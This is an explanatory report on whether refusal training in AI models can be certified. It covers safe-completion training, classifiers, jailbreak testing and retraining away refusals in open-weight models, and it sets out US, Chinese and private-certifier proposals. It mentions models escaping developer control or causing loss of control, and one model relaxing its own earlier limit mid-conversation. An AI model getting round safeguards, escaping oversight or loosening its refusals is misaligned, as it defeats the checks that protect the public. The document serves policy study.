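# Certifying that AI models are trained to refuse dangerous requests and that the training persists

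## What refusal training is and what a certificate of it would claim

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, how a passage continues. Its developer first trains it on a vast body of writing, from which it learns a good deal of chemistry, biology and programming, but no reliable tendency to withhold any of it. The developer then trains the model further to behave as an assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude. Refusal training is the part of this later work that teaches the model to decline dangerous requests, such as for help building a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. It works by changing the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds.

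To certify refusal training, a regulator or independent body would have to establish what the developer did to those numbers and how long the effect lasts. Neither is simple, because "refusal" no longer names a single behaviour and much of the refusing that users encounter comes from outside the trained model.

### How a model learns to refuse

Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning. Staff or an existing model write example requests and the replies the developer wants, and training adjusts the model's weights until it gives similar replies. Reinforcement learning follows. The model produces its own replies, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. With human feedback, people compare replies and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their preferences. With AI feedback, a model compares the replies, usually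 against written rules, which saves a great deal of human labour.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes deliberative alignment, the variant of refusal training that OpenAI used for its reasoning models o1 and o3. The developer attaches the relevant safety policy to each request and has a model reason through the policy before it answers. A second model, also given the policy, filters out unsafe answers. The developer then removes the policy from the requests and trains on the remaining examples, so that the finished model reasons from the policy without being given it.

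Until 2025 OpenAI used these methods to teach its models either to comply in full or to refuse outright. Yuan and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, explain why the company moved away from this approach. They gave o3 two requests for the same technical figures about igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance. The model answered in full when the request was worded like an engineering exercise, but refused when the wording was more suspicious. The training had taught it to react to the user's apparent intent, although the danger lay in the content of the reply. This is a serious defect in biology and cybersecurity, because a legitimate researcher and an attacker may send the same question, and a general answer may be harmless where a detailed one is not.

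Their replacement, "safe completions", scores the reply. The model learns three ways of responding: a direct answer, a high-level answer that leaves out operational detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and offers alternatives. In the reinforcement learning stage one reward model rates each reply for safety, $s$, and another for helpfulness, $h$, both between 0 and 1, and the final reward is the product:

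$$r = h \times s$$

Suppose a reply's reward is its helpfulness score multiplied by its safety score. A full answer to a dangerous question that scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety gets 0. A curt refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, and gets 0.1. A cautious general answer that scores 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety gets 0.6, so training pushes the model towards it. OpenAI changed its written policy to match, and now asks whether a reply would materially lower the barrier to harm.

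Yuan and colleagues tested safe-completion training on about 9,000 prompts drawn from ChatGPT traffic. GPT-5 Thinking, which was trained this way, gave safe replies more often than the refusal-trained o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. Those two models also differ in many other ways, so a matched pair of smaller models that differed only in safety training provides better evidence. In that pair, safe-completion training improved safety on dual-use prompts and left it about level on malicious ones, while the helpfulness of safe replies to malicious prompts rose by more than a point on a four-point scale. The pair were equally safe on 620 prompts about dangerous biology. Of the released models, GPT-5 Thinking also had milder failures, with 14.7% of its unsafe biology replies rated moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. OpenAI's own models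 did most of this grading, but human reviewers who had not seen the company's policy also rated the safe-completion models slightly safer.

According to *ALTSTEER* (2026), the wider research literature has moved the same way, though the paper's own method keeps the line between answering and refusing and makes the refusals more constructive. This shift complicates certification because safe completions are harder to count than flat refusals. Someone has to decide how much detail is too much, and at present the developer does. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the company's current flagship, uses "safe completion rate" as its main measure, meaning the share of cases in which the model's replies and actions stay within OpenAI's own policies. A certificate that a model "refuses dangerous requests" would mean little until someone had set the policy that defines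 a failure.

### Refusal in the weights and refusal around the model

If a person asks Claude for help with a cyberattack and gets none, the trained model may have declined, or a classifier, a separate and smaller model that screens the conversation, may have blocked the request. Anthropic tells users that in its products, a blocked request either pauses the conversation or passes to a less capable model. Refusal training is responsible only when the trained model itself declines.

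Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its newest models describes a two-stage screen for cybersecurity. A probe, which is a small detector that reads the numbers the model computes as it processes text, checks all traffic and passes on anything that looks related to cyber work. A second language model then examines the flagged exchange, and the two results together determine whether to block it. Such systems now need little computing power and interfere fairly little with ordinary use. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a version, built against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, that flagged 0.05% of real traffic, down from 0.38% for its predecessor. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking it without finding one jailbreak (a way of prompting that gets past safeguards) that drew fully detailed answers to all eight target questions.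 The researchers, all at Anthropic, write that no defence is perfectly robust.

The two kinds of refusal can differ widely, as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 show. Fable is open to the public behind strict classifiers, while vetted organisations can use Mythos with some of those restrictions relaxed. Because the two have identical weights, a certificate of training would be the same for both, even though Fable blocks cyber work that Mythos will carry out. On most interfaces, a cyber request that Fable's classifiers flag goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so the user's reply comes from weights that a certificate for Fable would not cover.

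How safely a model responds also depends on the system prompt, a block of standing instructions that developers put before each conversation in their own apps. With the classifiers off, Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 gave a harmless response to 94.67% of harmful single requests when it had no system prompt, and to 99.53% with the one used on the claude.ai website. The weights were the same in both tests. An outside business that builds on the model without that prompt gets the lower figure unless it writes good instructions of its own or the classifiers catch what the model lets through.

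OpenAI layers its defences in a similar way, with trained refusals, classifiers, and later detection of abusive accounts. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) credits new training techniques with raising the refusal rate on its cyber jailbreak tests from 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra. This is a real gain in the trained layer, but OpenAI chose the tests, and neither figure measures refusals in ordinary traffic. Even the trained layer may not have a single refusal threshold to certify. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company trained Astra to refuse more strictly for users whom OpenAI flags as potentially high risk, so testers with ordinary and flagged accounts would measure different behaviour from the same model.

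### That the training happened, and that it lasts

A certificate of refusal training would claim that the developer did the training and that the resulting refusal persists. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international standard for the vocabulary of testing and certification, uses different terms for checking these two kinds of claim. Verification confirms that a claim is true and suits events that have already happened, while validation confirms that a claim is plausible for a specific intended use and suits claims about the future. Records could verify that a developer ran a training stage in June, but validation could show only that the model will plausibly still refuse next March. Even conclusive proof of the June training would not rule out the model ceasing to refuse within a week.

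"Persists" also has at least five meanings, and a model can pass on one and fail on another.

The most familiar is persistence under hostile prompts. A user whose request is refused may reword it and try again, perhaps hundreds of times. OpenAI's test for this in the Astra system card counts the model as successful only if it avoids unsafe help on all $n$ attempts. This standard is severe but fair. If a model avoided unsafe help 99% of the time and each attempt were independent, it would pass 100 attempts with probability $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%.

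Refusal may also weaken over a long session. Anthropic's reviewers noticed that Mythos 5.1 sometimes relaxed a limit it had set earlier in the same conversation. A model that uses tools to run commands or operate other software could also do harm during a session and still end with a correct refusal. OpenAI therefore grades the model's actions in such sessions as well as its final message.

A bank might also fine-tune a model on its own customer letters and unintentionally make it refuse less often. The certificate would still describe the original model, which the bank no longer runs.

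Open-weight models are a harder case still. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them, run the model without classifiers, and retrain it to remove its refusals, and the developer cannot recall the copies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside scrutiny of AI companies, limits its scheme to models whose weights stay private and says that only part of it applies to open-weight models.

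Finally, refusal may not survive the developer's own updates. Between Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, the harmless response rate without a system prompt fell from 96.94% to 94.67%, while on claude.ai it barely changed, from 99.54% to 99.53%. The trained layer weakened but the layer above it compensated, so a certificate based on claude.ai would have missed the change. Using a comparison with Claude Opus 5, another recent model, Anthropic attributes most of the shortfall to questions about illegal drugs, under deliberately strict grading, which makes the drop less alarming for weapons. But in longer conversations without a system prompt, Mythos 5.1 also did worse than Mythos 5 on biological weapons.

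### Certificate, licence, attestation and audit

People who argue about AI oversight use four words that are easy to run together.

| Term | Who stands behind it | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate | A body other than the developer | A statement that a model meets a stated standard |
| Licence | A government | Permission without which nobody may train or release the model |
| Attestation | The developer, or hardware or software that signs records cryptographically | A signed statement of fact |
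| Audit | Usually an outside examiner | An examination of systems, records and practices against a standard |

A certificate is one possible result of an audit. A government can make a certificate a condition of a licence, or leave certificates voluntary and let customers and insurers ask for them. The most confusing term is "attestation", which has a broad and a narrow sense. ISO/IEC use it for any formal statement that requirements have been shown to be fulfilled. This includes both a certificate, which comes from a third party, and a developer's own statement, called a "declaration". In the narrower sense used in the table, an attestation about refusal training comes from the developer or its machines, and an outsider may not have checked it.

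The certificates most people have heard of would not help much here, because they concern how an organisation runs itself. *What is certification?* (2021), from the IAF, a former international forum of accreditation bodies, notes that people mostly associate certification with ISO 9001 and ISO 14001, the standards for quality management and environmental management. An equivalent certificate for AI could truthfully record that a company has a sound procedure for refusal training without establishing whether a model it has released refuses dangerous requests.

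Standards bodies have tools for certifying a product that changes. A certificate's scope for a model would have to specify the version, the configuration and the meanings of persistence it covers. Surveillance, in the ISO/IEC sense, means repeating the assessment at intervals to keep the certificate valid, and the issuer can suspend or withdraw a certificate that no longer holds. But Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate finding about an AI system may become misleading within days or weeks, and they want findings to lapse automatically once the assumptions behind them fail.

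### Four positions

People disagree about who, if anyone, should vouch for a model's refusals, and their views fall roughly into four camps. Supporters of government approval want a public agency to examine a model before release and have the power to block it. Supporters of licensed private certifiers want governments to authorise independent verification organisations, which are private bodies that would assess developers under public supervision. Brundage and colleagues make a similar case for private auditors, arguing that companies should not assess themselves and that governments may lack the expertise and agility to do all the auditing. Supporters of developer attestation want each company to sign a statement about its own safeguards and answer for its accuracy. Opponents of certifying refusal argue that the behaviour is too easily undone, or too poor a proxy for safety, to be officially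 certified.

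## The case for government approval before release

Supporters of government approval argue that a model should be checked before release if it could cause harm that nobody can undo. A carmaker can recall a faulty car, and a court can make the company pay the people it injured. Neither remedy does much good once a pathogen is spreading, or once thousands of people hold copies of an open-weight model whose refusals anyone can train away. In its proposed Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic (2026) singles out biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control of AI systems and automated AI research because the harm could be severe, hard to reverse and within reach of models in the near term.

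Developers also compete on speed. Suppose two companies have rival models ready to release, and each would like another month to strengthen its model's refusals. If only one waits, it loses customers to the other, and the public gains little because the rival's model, with its weaker refusals, is on sale anyway. Both companies might prefer a rule that made them wait, but neither can impose one. According to Anthropic's *Policy* page, only governments can set industry-wide rules with the force of law.

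A government can also demand what a developer would rather keep private. An examiner needs training records, and probably access to the model without its outer safeguards, to find out whether refusal training took place. Mike Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the Washington think tank Third Way, points out that American developers voluntarily submit models to CAISI, the US government's AI testing body, and can stop at any time. In September 2026, a coalition including Consumer Reports and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) likewise told Senate leaders that voluntary commitments cover only what companies allow. It asked for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits.

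These arguments support mandatory examinations more clearly than they support examinations run by the government, since a state could require an examination and leave private bodies to carry it out. Supporters of government approval insist that someone with public authority be able to block a model before its release.

### From licences to a power to block

In May 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that a new agency should license AI development above a certain scale of capability and be able to revoke the licence. He also suggested tests that a model would have to pass before deployment, such as one for whether it could copy itself and escape its developer's control, and audits by experts independent of both the company and the agency. His examples concerned what a model could do, not whether it would refuse to do it, and most later proposals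 have kept that emphasis.

Two months later, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defended the idea more fully. It described three difficulties: dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to make a deployed model reliably safe, and models spread, by theft or open publication, to people nobody supervises. It proposed safety standards, registration and reporting so that regulators could see what companies were building, and enforcement that might include licences. A government could require a licence to release a model or, more intrusively, to train one. Refusal falls under the second difficulty, because users kept finding ways around safeguards that had looked adequate. The paper therefore called for monitoring after release as well as assessment before it.

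In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed a framework for legislation to license AI developers. An independent oversight body would license developers of sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, and of models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. Developers would have to maintain programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting. The licence would have depended on these company procedures, and the framework did not specify a result that each model had to reach.

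Later bills put more weight on testing the model itself. ARI's *Senators intro bipartisan AI bill to mitigate existential risks* describes a proposed Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office, which would test frontier models for extreme risks before deployment. The bill, S. 5616 (U.S. Congress, 2024), lapsed when that Congress ended.

Hawley and Blumenthal went on to introduce the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains that the Department of Energy would test any model that took more than $10^{26}$ operations to train, and that a developer could not deploy the model without taking part. The developer would have to supply code, training data, weights and architectural details on request, which is roughly what an outsider would need to check a claim about refusal training.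 The department would use them to estimate the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents", including loss of control and weaponisation by foreign adversaries. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) reports a penalty of at least $1 million a day for violations. The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee.

In July 2026 Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, announced another proposal, the Secure AI Development Act. It would require government testing of the most advanced models before deployment but leave incident reporting voluntary, according to Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026). Warner compared the tests to safety standards for drugs and cars, according to Sen. Mark Warner's office (2026).

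In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a law that would apply to his own company. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he argued that regulators should treat frontier models as the Federal Aviation Administration treats aircraft, requiring technical testing and audits, and should have the power to block or reverse a release. He had previously held a different view. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 the risks were too unclear for legislators to target, and that an early law might have produced paperwork while missing the real dangers. Anthropic therefore backed transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois, which require developers to disclose safety procedures and incidents.

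Amodei changed his mind because Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic built in 2026, found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities. He takes this as proof that AI has become a matter of national strategic importance. He thinks biological risks may follow soon, but that is a forecast, and the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence on cyber risks. Most of the evidence he relies on comes from Anthropic. He leaves open the possibility of stricter measures if models come to resemble weaponisable nuclear material more than aircraft.

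Sexton's memo of August 2026 proposes something closer to a strict approval requirement. Every new frontier model would undergo an independent evaluation of whether it is safe to release, and a model that failed could not be released to the public. Sexton would give trusted defenders of critical infrastructure access to a model first, and would set time limits on decisions to block or release. CAISI could do the vetting itself, or the government could license private organisations to do it. Sexton describes the drawbacks of both options and does not favour either.

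### Who decides, and on what standard

Anthropic's framework and the bill it later drafted show how broadly the word "approval" can be used. The framework applies only to developers that train models with more than $10^{25}$ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would test their models for the four listed risks and publish a system card for each materially more capable model and a risk report every six months. Within six months of the law's enactment, they would have to engage a qualified outside evaluator, who would have access to the unredacted reports and the most capable models and would publish a review.

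The government enters at the end of this process. In the version that Anthropic sets out most fully, an agency could act on four kinds of violation:

1. The developer has not completed or published the required documents.
2. The evaluator was unqualified or had a stake in the result.
3. The evaluator had too little time or access.
4. The developer's assessment or the outside evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophic harm from the models as deployed, even with their safeguards active.

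The remedies range from fines to a ban on deploying further models and, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. Anthropic presents these as options for legislators to combine. One option would bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk, so it could only enforce findings made by others.

AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reported in October 2026 that Anthropic had confirmed it was circulating a draft bill, the AEGIS Act, among lawmakers. The draft is narrower than the framework. According to *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Baker Botts, the government could block a model only for a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model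 escaping its developer's control. The draft does not include automated AI research, the framework's other category.

Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Department of Commerce could halt a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington, and no other federal agency could suspend one. Outside evaluators, registered with the department, would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* adds that developers could pay these evaluators, provided the fee did not depend on the findings. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a House bill built around licensed private assessors.

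| Proposal | Models or developers covered | What examiners look for | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill, 2025 | Models trained with over $10^{26}$ operations | Likelihood of adverse incidents, including loss of control and weaponisation | No deployment without Energy Department testing |
| Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | Over $10^{25}$ operations, plus a revenue or spending threshold | Four catastrophic risks, after safeguards | An agency, on listed violations, perhaps only through a court |
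| AEGIS draft, October 2026 | The largest developers | Serious risks, tested by developers and reviewed by registered evaluators | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |

Under the AEGIS draft, a developer can release a model without permission unless the government finds a reason to stop it and wins in court. This makes the draft one of the milder approval proposals, and a supporter of licensing could fairly say that it isn't one. Its threshold is also high. Baker Botts notes that none of the incidents that leading developers have recently disclosed caused damage on that scale or widespread deaths. The standard covers future harm, so a court could act before a disaster happens, but the department would have to prove that an unprecedented kind of disaster was imminent.

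A Senate bill for an AI Safety Board would come closer to true examination before release, because it would require access to a model 45 days beforehand. Opponents blocked it in September 2026. That month, senators were also discussing a legal duty for developers to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. Under the proposal, the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers had taken these steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported that negotiators also wanted a power to block unsafe models and to override state AI laws. The talks had stalled by 29 September, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026).

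President Trump's opposition is one obstacle to an approval requirement. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) quotes him warning that strong regulation would drive AI companies into bankruptcy. The November midterm elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers of Congress from January 2027, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) found the likely shape of AI legislation still unclear. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects a push on frontier-model safety, though divided government makes its scope and timing uncertain. In early December, the United States had no approval requirement in force, and AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) still described the accord that Trump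 and leading AI executives signed in September as voluntary.

### Would the American proposals test refusal?

Anthropic's framework sets no refusal test, because its obligations cover safeguards in general and refusal training is only one of them. An evaluator would assess the danger remaining with all safeguards working, so a model with mediocre refusals could pass if it also had a strong classifier, and a model too weak to help an attacker could pass with no refusals. Baker Botts, CNA and AFP describe tests for serious risks in their published accounts of the AEGIS draft, but mention no required refusal rate. The 45 days of access in the AI Safety Board bill would give examiners time to test refusal, but access by itself does not set a standard that a model could fail.

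Leaving refusal out is sensible. Amodei says that Anthropic has repeatedly seen fixed lists of safety requirements go wrong in its own voluntary policies. Items that matter little can take up 95% of the compliance effort, while the largest risks are missing from the list. A statutory refusal score could easily become one of those items. Developers would train towards the official questions, and they would still have to report the score after the main dangers had changed. If the law regulates the remaining risk instead, developers can choose the safeguards that work.

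The drawback is that the standard is hard to apply. Suppose an evaluator finds that a model refuses 99% of requests for help with a cyberattack. Whether the remaining 1% creates an imminent risk of $1 billion in damage depends on how many people try, how often they retry, what the other safeguards catch and whether the attackers could use the answer, none of which the refusal rate measures. The Commerce Department or the developer could use a certificate of refusal as evidence before a judge, but it could not decide the case.

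The framework addresses durability only indirectly. A developer must publish a new system card when it releases a more capable model, or when it deploys a model with "materially weaker safeguards" than a comparable earlier one. This rule would cover an update that badly damaged refusals on biological weapons, but it might well miss a decline like the one between Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, which Anthropic attributed mostly to drug questions.

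The six-monthly risk report gives evaluators another chance to notice decline, though six months is a long time at the current rate of releases. The framework also counts a malicious, unauthorised change to a model's weights as a critical incident, which the developer must report within 15 days. This would cover an intruder who stole a model and removed its refusals. The rule fits badly where a developer has published the weights and allowed anyone to modify them, and the framework has no separate rule for open-weight models. Approval before release is most useful for these models, because nobody can stop them from spreading once they are released.

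### China's refusal test

China already makes providers test refusal before they offer a chatbot to the public. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, which took effect in August 2023, require a security assessment and a filing with the authorities for services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this covers most public chatbots. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, runs the filing system through its provincial and national offices. The filing works much like a licence, because a provider that must file cannot lawfully launch until the regulator accepts the filing. The regulator counted 302 filed services by the end of 2024.

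The detailed test comes from TC260-003, a technical document that China's national cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024. The provider may assess the service itself or hire a third party. It must build several question banks, including one with at least 2,000 questions, covering 31 kinds of risk, to check whether the service generates unsafe content. Assessors draw at least 1,000 questions from this bank, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.

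In a separate test of refusal, the provider assembles at least 500 questions that the model should refuse. Assessors draw a random sample of at least 300, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. A second bank has at least 500 questions that the model should answer, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of a sample of 300. With the smallest permitted samples, a model can pass even if it answers 15 dangerous questions and refuses 15 legitimate ones.

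This design has several merits. A model that refused everything would fail, which rules out the easiest way of gaming a refusal score. The thresholds are public, so a provider knows what it has to achieve. The document also requires a provider to repeat the safety assessment after important updates, which matters because a result applies only to the version tested. Its successor, the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025 and reportedly has the same thresholds of at least 95% for the refusal rate and no more than 5% for wrongful refusals.

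However, the test is a weak measure of durability because it samples answers to a list of questions and sets no attack budget, meaning the data, computing, time and skill that a tester should assume an attacker has. A provider can pass without learning how its model holds up against someone who attacks it for a week. Repeating the assessment after updates also does not cover copies that other people retrain. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity published a retrained version of R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. A filing in China could not stop Perplexity from retraining its copy to answer political questions that the original avoided.

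The questions a model must refuse cover 17 kinds of risk under two headings. The first is content that violates "core socialist values", which includes incitement to subvert state power, damage to the national image, separatism, terrorism, violence and pornography. The second is discrimination by ethnicity, religion, sex, age and similar traits. TC260-003 mentions malware and biological and chemical weapons among longer-term risks that deserve attention, but sets no separate refusal quota for them. The cap on wrongful refusals also has a political side, because the questions a model should answer include ones on China's political system, history and national heroes. A provider cannot avoid those subjects by having the model refuse to answer, and the separate content test applies to the answers it gives.

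China has therefore shown that a government can administer a numerical refusal test across hundreds of services. Keeping weapons knowledge from a determined attacker was not the test's main purpose, and China has not shown that such a test does so. A 5% failure rate would be very poor for usable instructions on spreading a disease, though it may be tolerable for remarks that embarrass officials. The Chinese system is also the clearest example opponents of approval have of what a government may require models to refuse once it has an approval system.

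### Political interference, delay and too few testers

Americans who fear political control of AI releases can point to a domestic example. Sexton argues that the federal government already has a standing veto in practice, citing the June 2026 export-control directive that suspended Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. He objects that officials acted without a systematic evaluation or a finding that Fable was riskier than its rivals, while the administration was in open dispute with Anthropic. An agency under the White House could do the same with better documentation. A president might delay a model from a company that had criticised him, or approve a dangerous one from a friendly company.

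Anthropic's framework would limit the agency's discretion. The agency could act only on the listed violations, would have to treat equally capable models alike, and could not favour or punish a developer for reasons unrelated to its models' evaluation record or risk. Developers could seek quick review by a court. The AEGIS draft goes further by sending every case to a judge and barring other agencies from acting. An official could still bring a weak case, but it would be harder to win, and the developer would learn the grounds for it. If the president can already suspend a model by directive, a statute with fixed grounds and a role for a judge would reduce political discretion. This is a strong argument, but it depends on Congress closing the other routes to suspending a model.

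Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted accusations that Anthropic wants strict regulation to lock in its own dominance. The framework's revenue and spending thresholds partly address this concern by exempting small competitors from the cost of compliance. But they would also free a small developer that trained a dangerous model cheaply from every obligation, and Anthropic itself suggests that a threshold based on capability may eventually have to replace one based on computing.

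Delay is a more practical worry. Developers release frontier models every few months, while agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration can take years over a decision, as Sexton notes. An approval queue could keep useful models from hospitals and from the people who defend computer networks. It could also reduce safety by delaying updates that improve refusals. Sexton proposes evaluating models throughout development, so that the examiner is already familiar with a model by the end, and giving trusted defenders early access.

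The framework would speed up enforcement with fast-tracked lawsuits and, for imminent risks, temporary orders that lapse unless a court upholds them. It also requires a new system card only for a material change, which limits the number of full disclosures. But every such limit leaves some updates unexamined, and refusal can weaken in an update that nobody thought material. Fast approval conflicts with close attention to whether refusal training persists, and none of the American proposals resolves that conflict.

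The shortage of testers may be the hardest problem in the short run. CAISI has a budget of $15 million, which Sexton considers too little to assess models reliably and systematically. He wants Congress to provide at least $100 million a year, a figure the conservative America First Policy Institute also supports. Anthropic concedes that there is not yet a mature community of independent evaluators, though its framework would require developers to hire an independent evaluator within six months. Amodei acknowledges an older objection, associated with the economist Friedrich Hayek, that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions about complicated trade-offs.

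Supporters reply that the government has an advantage in judging whether an answer would truly help someone build a weapon, because this may require classified knowledge. Sexton expects CAISI to face fewer obstacles to using such knowledge than private companies would. That is a reason for the government to have a role in setting and marking the most sensitive tests, even if outside bodies do the rest. But until Congress pays for testers, a mandatory approval system would either delay models or approve them after a superficial check. A certificate based on such a check might be worse than none, because people would rely on it.

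### The First Amendment

A different objection comes from American constitutional law. When a government requires permission before someone may publish, courts call the requirement a prior restraint, and the Supreme Court has treated such restraints with deep suspicion since *Near v. Minnesota* (1931). If releasing a model counts as publishing, requiring a licence to release one looks like a prior restraint.

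Courts have not settled whether a model counts as protected speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export controls on encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. That reasoning applies less clearly to a model's weights, since nobody can read billions of numbers as an argument. The court also accepted that what software does may affect the government's interest in regulating it. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal trial judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of the case, to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. That preliminary ruling does not bind other courts, and the Supreme Court has not decided the question.

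Supporters of approval can point to the gravity of the danger. In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), a federal judge temporarily barred a magazine from printing an article about the design of the hydrogen bomb, which suggests that a court may tolerate a restraint when the feared harm is mass destruction. But the government abandoned the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, so such restraints may not work well.

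Procedure also matters. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state film-licensing board, the Supreme Court required the censor to go to court promptly and bear the burden of proof. The AEGIS draft is similar in that the model may be released unless the government convinces a judge otherwise. A scheme that let an agency keep a model off the market by not responding would be much more open to legal challenge.

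A rule requiring a model to decline certain subjects, or to leave out a certain level of detail, would be even more vulnerable to legal challenge than a test of whether the model can escape its developer's control. The test concerns what the model does, while the rule depends on the content of what it writes, and American courts apply their strictest scrutiny to most content-based rules. A requirement limited to usable instructions for mass-casualty weapons might survive that scrutiny, but China's list, which includes protecting the national image, plainly would not. An American regulator would therefore have a stronger legal position if it used refusal results as evidence of how dangerous a model remains than if it issued an official list of questions the model must not answer.

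## The case for licensed private certifiers

A government can license private bodies to examine AI models instead of employing examiners itself. It can set the standard they apply and withdraw the licence of any that does the job badly. Many supporters of this approach agree that examination should be mandatory but doubt that a public agency can carry it out.

CAISI's $15 million budget limits whom it can hire, while a private certifier could charge fees and pay researchers closer to industry salaries. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), a Massachusetts Democrat and co-author of the main House bill, also argues that private organisations are inherently more agile than a federal regulator. Fathom (2026), the nonprofit that developed the idea of independent verification organisations (IVOs), wants the law to set one public goal and let competing verifiers improve their own methods. This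 would avoid the fixed lists of requirements that Amodei warns against.

Supporters also hope that private certifiers will resist political pressure. An official who dislikes a company would find it harder to delay its model if the technical finding came from someone outside the government. The protection is only partial, because the government would still license the certifiers and could use that power to pressure them.

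The claims about speed and expertise are still largely predictions, since Congress has not passed the House bill and California adopted its version only in September 2026. The group of supporters is also smaller than it might appear. The California Senate Rules Committee (2026) lists Fathom as the source of California's bill, and Dean Ball was a Fathom fellow when he wrote an influential early version of the proposal.

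### Ball's exchange of certification for legal protection

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes optional certification. A developer could submit to a government-authorised private body, which would check that it met a "heightened standard of care". In return, the law would protect the developer from tort liability (civil lawsuits for wrongfully causing harm) when customers misused its models.

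Suppose a criminal uses a chatbot to break into a hospital's computers. The hospital could try to sue the developer for releasing a model with weak safeguards, and the developer would have to defend those safeguards in court. Under Ball's scheme, a certified developer would be protected from that suit, although the hospital could still pursue the criminal.

A developer would join if the liability shield was worth more to it than the cost of qualifying. A company that expected misuse lawsuits to cost $100 million a year would spend $20 million on certification and better safeguards. A company that expected few lawsuits, or had too few assets to be worth suing, would have little reason to join. Some of the developers most in need of examination might therefore stay out.

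The government would get closer oversight without hiring every examiner, and could authorise several bodies to see which approach worked best. The certifiers would want developers' business, but would also need to keep their authorisation. Ball wants them to compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance, with safeguards against a "race to the bottom". The people a misused model might harm would benefit if certification prevented attacks, but if it failed, they would be unable to win damages from a developer with the money to pay them.

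Ball would regulate companies rather than models because developers can change a model's weights almost weekly. He says governance should encourage practices such as resisting jailbreaks and monitoring use. A certificate for a company's practices, like ISO 9001, would survive frequent updates better than one tied to a single version, but a buyer could not tell from it what the current version refuses. Ball concedes that developers of open-weight models cannot guarantee some safeguards, and he says the solution is unclear.

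### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would make examination compulsory for the largest developers. Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Rep. Trahan introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026).

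Developers must retain an IVO if they have trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations and, over the previous three years, had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. A second tier, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in spending, needs only an annual audit of whether the company followed its own published safety framework. A company could pass that audit by following a poor framework. An IVO would have to judge whether the framework, and the protections it produces, are good enough.

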